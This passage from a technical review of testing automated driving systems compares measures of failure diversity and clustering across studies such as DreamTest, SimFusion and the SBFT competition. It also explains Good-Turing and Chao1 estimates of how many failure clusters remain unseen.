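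Gains may not carry over from one simulated benchmark to another. In *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, one fine-tune raised the pass rate on the Odyssey benchmark by 8.2 percentage points but produced no detectable gain on two others, HUGSIM and AlpaSim. Another fine-tune, on examples of recovering from a disturbance, improved the model's response to pushes that the researchers injected but did not improve the turns it drove unaided.

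Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. They compared the original model with two repaired versions. They made the first by training the model on recorded situations, and the second by training the first further as it drove in simulation.

| Version | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3% | 1 of 5 |
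| Trained on recorded situations | 42.9% | 4 of 5 |
| Trained further by driving in simulation | 85.9% | 2 of 5 |

The version that was best in simulation came second on the track, so a tester who relied on the simulator would have missed the version that did best in these trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that its extra training favoured the first step of each plan at the expense of the rest. However, five runs are too few to be sure of the order, and even the difference between 1 of 5 and 4 of 5 would arise by chance about one time in five.

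A real test is easier to arrange when the cluster has a stated condition. For glare, the engineers can record a dummy at several distances while the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, and make matching recordings later in the day and without the dummy. They should keep these recordings out of the training data. If the repaired detector passes in simulation but fails on the recordings, the remaining failures form a new cluster, and the engineers should first examine how the simulated scenes differ from the recorded ones.

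## Counting distinct failures and estimating what was missed

Engineers who repeat a search after a repair, or try a second search tool, have to compare two sets of failures. Set size is a poor guide, because a large set can consist mostly of repeats of the same failure. Engineers instead use several measures of variety, and which search looks better can depend on the measure.

### Four measures of variety

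A fair comparison starts by pooling the failures from all the searches and clustering the pool once, so that every search faces the same clusters. The usual measures are:

- **Average pairwise distance** is the mean distance between two failures in a search's set. It needs no clusters.
- **Clusters covered** is the number of clusters that contain at least one of the search's failures.
- **Share of known clusters reached** is that number divided by the number of clusters in the pool. Many studies call it coverage.
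- **Entropy** is the measure of evenness already used to detect mode collapse. For m clusters with shares pᵢ, it equals −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log m. Here m can be the number of clusters the search reached or the number in the whole pool.

In an invented example, five clusters lie at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on a single scaled parameter, and two searches return ten failures each. Search A returns five failures at 0 and five at 1. Search B returns six at 0 and one at each of the other positions.

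| Measure | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Clusters covered | 2 | 5 |
| Share of known clusters reached | 40% | 100% |
| Entropy, relative to clusters reached | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Entropy, relative to all five clusters | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Search A has the higher average distance because 25 of its 45 pairs are a full unit apart, but it missed three of the five clusters. Search B is better for someone who needs a list of distinct failures. B would also score better on the Coverage Inverted Distance from the valet-parking study, but calculating that requires a reference map of the failure region.

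A search that returns more failures has more chances to reach each cluster, so comparing searches at equal numbers of failures shows which one finds more varied failures. Comparing them at equal numbers of simulations shows how many clusters each finds for the same computing time.

### Replayed failures in DreamTest

Several recent studies take their cluster measures from INDAGO, a tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023). INDAGO tests control policies trained by reinforcement learning. To run fewer simulations, it uses a surrogate, a model that needs little compute and learns from the policy's training records to predict which tests will fail.

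*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends INDAGO into INDAGO-NEXUS, which also rewards a test for its distance from those already selected. On a parking task, INDAGO-NEXUS found fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 compared with 14.5) but covered more clusters of behaviour (7 compared with 5). On a self-driving car task, it covered 5.5 clusters compared with 3. Its entropy on that task was higher for clusters based on the car's behaviour (72% compared with 34%) but slightly lower for clusters based on the test parameters (57% compared with 62%).

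In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the surrogate with a world model, a network that learns how a test unfolds step by step and can simulate it internally. They tested three policies: one for parking a car, one for keeping a humanoid robot upright, and one for driving a simulated car called DonkeyCar along generated roads. Each method submitted 50 tests per run to the real simulator, and they repeated every run ten times.

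Some of these searches start from failures in the training records and can return those same failures. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a failure as novel only if its parameters, rounded to four decimal places, differed from those of every recorded failure. They then clustered the novel failures with k-means at every k from 2 to 40 and counted the clusters that each run covered.

On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures per run, or 74% of its tests. But 33.0 of these were exact replays, and the other 3.8 covered an average of 1.1 clusters. Simple ranking uses the same world models to score 3,000 random candidates, then simulates the 50 most likely to fail. It found 12.2 novel failures in 4.8 clusters. Part of the difference in clusters comes from the number of novel failures, since 3.8 failures can cover at most 3.8 clusters.

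Xu and colleagues suggest that the world model was too accurate for the genetic algorithm. The model identified the dense failure region around a known road so precisely that the search stayed there, while less accurate surrogates let the search drift away and cover more clusters.

Trying every k was also useful because the best-performing surrogate sometimes depended on k. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every k on the parking and humanoid tasks. On DonkeyCar, several other surrogates covered more clusters than DreamTest at small k but fewer at large k.

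The clusters also depend on how the study handled runs of different lengths, which was to add zeros to the end of the shorter ones. For DonkeyCar, the recorded quantity is the distance from the centre of the road, so an added zero represents a car in the middle of the road. Two cars that leave the road in the same way but at different times can therefore appear to behave differently. Xu and colleagues describe novelty and clusters as proxies for distinct faults and root causes.

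The comparison between DreamTest and INDAGO-NEXUS covers only parking, the one task that the released version of INDAGO-NEXUS supports. INDAGO-NEXUS found 5.7 novel failures per run. DreamTest found 10.2 with a single world model and 14.5 with ten, using a search that improves one test at a time. The world model does not account for the whole difference, because INDAGO's older surrogate with an ordinary genetic algorithm found 5.4, and averaging ten such surrogates raised this to 11.2. These figures count novel failures rather than clusters, so they do not measure the variety that INDAGO-NEXUS aims for.

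### Groups that are too broad or too narrow

In the results of *SimFusion*, the best search by one measure is the worst by another. For each scenario, SimFusion predicts whether a fast and a slow simulator will agree, and uses the fast one if so. Sorokin and colleagues compared it with either simulator alone and with a surrogate that predicts a test's score. They clustered the failures by features such as minimum distance and maximum speed. The table gives the share of known clusters each search reached, followed by entropy.

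| Approach | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 23%, 64% | 0%, 0% | 22%, 31% |
| Slow simulator only | 60%, 80% | 83%, 32% | 77%, 48% |
| Surrogate | 11%, 91% | 17%, 7% | 55%, 54% |
| SimFusion | 94%, 43% | 100%, 34% | 88%, 58% |

In emergency braking, SimFusion had the highest coverage and the lowest entropy, while the surrogate search had the lowest coverage (11%) and the highest entropy (91%). That 91% must be relative to only the clusters that the surrogate search reached. The four approaches found about 3,000 failures in this scenario, and a cluster needed at least three members, so there were at most about 1,000 clusters. A search that reached 11% of them could not have had an entropy above 68% relative to the full set. Entropy calculated this way can be high even when a search misses most of the clusters, so a study should always report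 coverage with it.

SimFusion led in coverage partly because it found more failures, an average of 247 per run in this scenario compared with 76 for the slow simulator. But the number of failures does not explain the surrogate's low coverage, since the surrogate found 164 failures and still reached only 11% of the clusters.

Coverage of 100% means only that a search reached every cluster found by any of the compared searches. It can also mean that the clusters are too broad. When Sorokin and Friedl tested models that answer questions about cabin scenes, both their guided search and random search reached every cluster for three of the five models. For one of those three, GPT-5-Chat, entropy was still higher for guided search (97%) than for random search (92%).

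Groups can also be too narrow. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest between six tools that generate roads on which a car with a lane-keeping system leaves its lane. The organisers described each failure by four features: how many directions the road covers, its sharpest curvature, how much the steering varied and the car's average position in the lane. They calculated these only for the 30 metres before and after where the car left its lane.

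Ten intervals per feature give 10,000 cells. The organisers took all the cells that any tool had filled in any run, and scored each tool by the average share of them that it filled in one run. The winner, CRAG, scored 13.8% on the driving agent built into the BeamNG simulator and 8.5% on a neural network called DAVE-2. (The printed ranking appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by the failure counts.)

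On BeamNG's agent, CRAG averaged 43.3 failures per run, while a tool called RoadSign averaged 1.8 and scored 0.6% for coverage. All six tools gained roughly 0.3 percentage points of coverage per failure. Biagiola and colleagues interpret the similar trends in failures and coverage as a sign that the failures were quite diverse. Another possible explanation is that the cells were so small that similar failures rarely shared one, in which case the score would mostly reflect the number of failures.

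### Counting true causes in ordinary software

Driving studies cannot establish which grouping of failures is right, because nobody knows how many causes there are. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al.) avoided this problem in its experiment by treating two crashes as the same bug if one minimal patch stopped both.

They tested cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled C++ code. They built 812 versions from its development history and ran every crashing input on each one. Since a memory error does not always crash a program, they added checks that report such errors directly. They also inspected each fix by hand and split one that combined five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the crashing inputs.

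| Way of counting | Count | Per true bug |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that exercised different parts of the code | 57,044 | About 6,340 |
| Fingerprints based on the chain of function calls | 595 | 66 |
| Patches | 9 | 1 |

Dividing by 66 would not correct the second count, because the error varied too much between bugs. One bug produced 362 fingerprints, while another, with 568 crashing inputs, produced only one. A third bug had two crashing inputs, and both of its fingerprints also appeared in crashes from other bugs. Removing duplicates by fingerprint could therefore have discarded both of the inputs that revealed it.

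The miscount also affects comparisons between search tools. The fuzzer AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than its predecessor AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but it found only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Every run found the same three bugs and none found all nine, so running the search several times was more informative than collecting more crashes in one run.

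Researchers still count failures by fingerprint. *FunFuzz* (2026) uses error messages and call chains to identify unique failures, and reports 14 in the GCC compiler, compared with 9 and 5 for two other fuzzers. The ranking of the fuzzers may well be right, but the number of bugs could be lower or higher than 14. *FuzzerAid* (2022) instead used developers' patches to label crashes before it tested a grouping method, and included at most 250 crashes per bug so that common bugs did not dominate the test.

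A learned detector has no equivalent of a minimal patch, because retraining changes the whole network. Two failures can therefore disappear together without sharing a cause. In the pedestrian example, retraining on glare images also made rain failures begin at a lower rain intensity. Hand-written planning software is closer to the fuzzing case, and a tester could also insert known faults into it and check whether the clusters separate them.

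### Estimating the unseen share

A correct list of clusters can still be incomplete. *STADS* (2018) compares testing to ecological fieldwork, in which researchers catch animals to estimate how many species live in an area. Its main hypothesis is that the species seen only once or twice provide almost all the available information about unseen species. Its tools include the Good-Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German naval codes.

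Suppose that each failure is an independent draw that falls in cluster i with probability pᵢ. The probability that cluster i is still unseen after n failures is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the unseen clusters have an expected total share of:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The probability that exactly one of the n failures falls in cluster i is n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all clusters gives the expected value of f₁, the number of clusters seen once, or singletons. Dividing by n gives:

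expected f₁ / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the expected unseen share after n − 1 failures. One more failure makes little difference when n is large, so:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

A tester can check the logic by setting aside each failure in turn. The other n − 1 failures include none from the same cluster only if that cluster is a singleton, which is true for f₁ of the n failures.

With 60 failures and 4 singletons, the estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new cluster is 4 / 60, or 6.7%. This estimate is imprecise because 4 is a small count. If the number of singletons follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% range is roughly 2% to 17%.

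The 6.7% is a share of failures, which could come from one missing cluster or from fifty rare ones. If the failures come from randomly drawn driving situations and the system fails in 1% of them, the unseen clusters account for about 0.07% of situations. The estimate does not measure how severe those failures are.

*STADS* also uses the Chao1 formula, which estimates the total number of clusters from the number observed, S, and the numbers seen once and twice, f₁ and f₂:

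S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

If the 60 failures form 14 clusters, four with one failure each and two with two each, the estimated total is 14 + 3.9, or about 18 clusters. Such estimates can be far off. In one fuzzing run in *STADS*, where the "species" were paths through an image-decoding program, the estimated total after 12 hours was about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

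Both estimates depend on the grouping. A descriptor that includes the location on the map, as scenoRITA's does, can turn one fault into many singletons and inflate the estimated unseen share. Good-Turing also assumes one item per sample. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimate can be far too high when one run reveals many new items together, such as lines of code. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. Counting clusters avoids this problem because each failure belongs to only one cluster.

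### Why guided search breaks the estimate

The derivation of the unseen-share estimate requires independent draws with fixed probabilities, but a guided search uses earlier results to choose the next test. Suppose the search finds one glare failure and then produces 59 variants of it. No failure type appears exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is zero, even though the search has missed failures caused by distant rain, which make up a fifth of the failures in operation.

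Rewarding novelty can push the estimate the other way, because the search leaves each new cluster as soon as it finds it. Removing duplicates before counting has an even stronger effect. If the tester keeps one failure per cluster, every cluster is a singleton and the estimate is 100%, whatever the search found.

The probabilities also change during the search, because a fuzzer guided by feedback becomes more likely to find a given error over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) propose estimators that correct for this in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. For example, ten minutes into the *STADS* run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% after another five minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

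The bias may shrink as the search runs longer. One hypothesis is that it becomes negligible once the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this on programs whose reachable code is known. Until such results exist for driving simulators, a tester should not apply Good-Turing directly to the output of a guided search.

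### What a safety argument can claim

A tester can avoid the problem by using the guided search to build the list of clusters and a separate random sample to check it. The tester finalizes the list and the rule that assigns failures to clusters, then draws new failures independently from the operating distribution. If 60 new failures all belong to listed clusters, the tester can be 95% confident that unlisted clusters contain less than 4.9% of failures (1 − 0.05^(1/60)).

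Collecting 60 random failures takes about 6,000 simulations at a failure rate of 1%, and about 60 million at a rate of one in a million. A trained sampler such as DiFS could supply the failures faster, but the check would also miss any failure mode that the sampler misses. For example, if the sampler produced only glare failures, a list that left out distant rain would appear complete.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that a security certificate should give a statistical guarantee and the conditions under which it holds. For a driving system, those conditions include the simulator, the parameter ranges, the requirement, the assumed operating distribution and the clustering rule. A claim could then read: "In this simulator and under this operating distribution, we are 95% confident that failures outside the 14 listed clusters make up less than 4.9% of all failures."

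If collecting random failures takes too many simulations, testers have to base their argument on the guided search alone. They can list the triggering conditions that controlled tests have confirmed and report how many simulations and restarts they have run since adding the last one. The number of conditions listed is a minimum, and the search provides no statistical upper bound on how many others exist.
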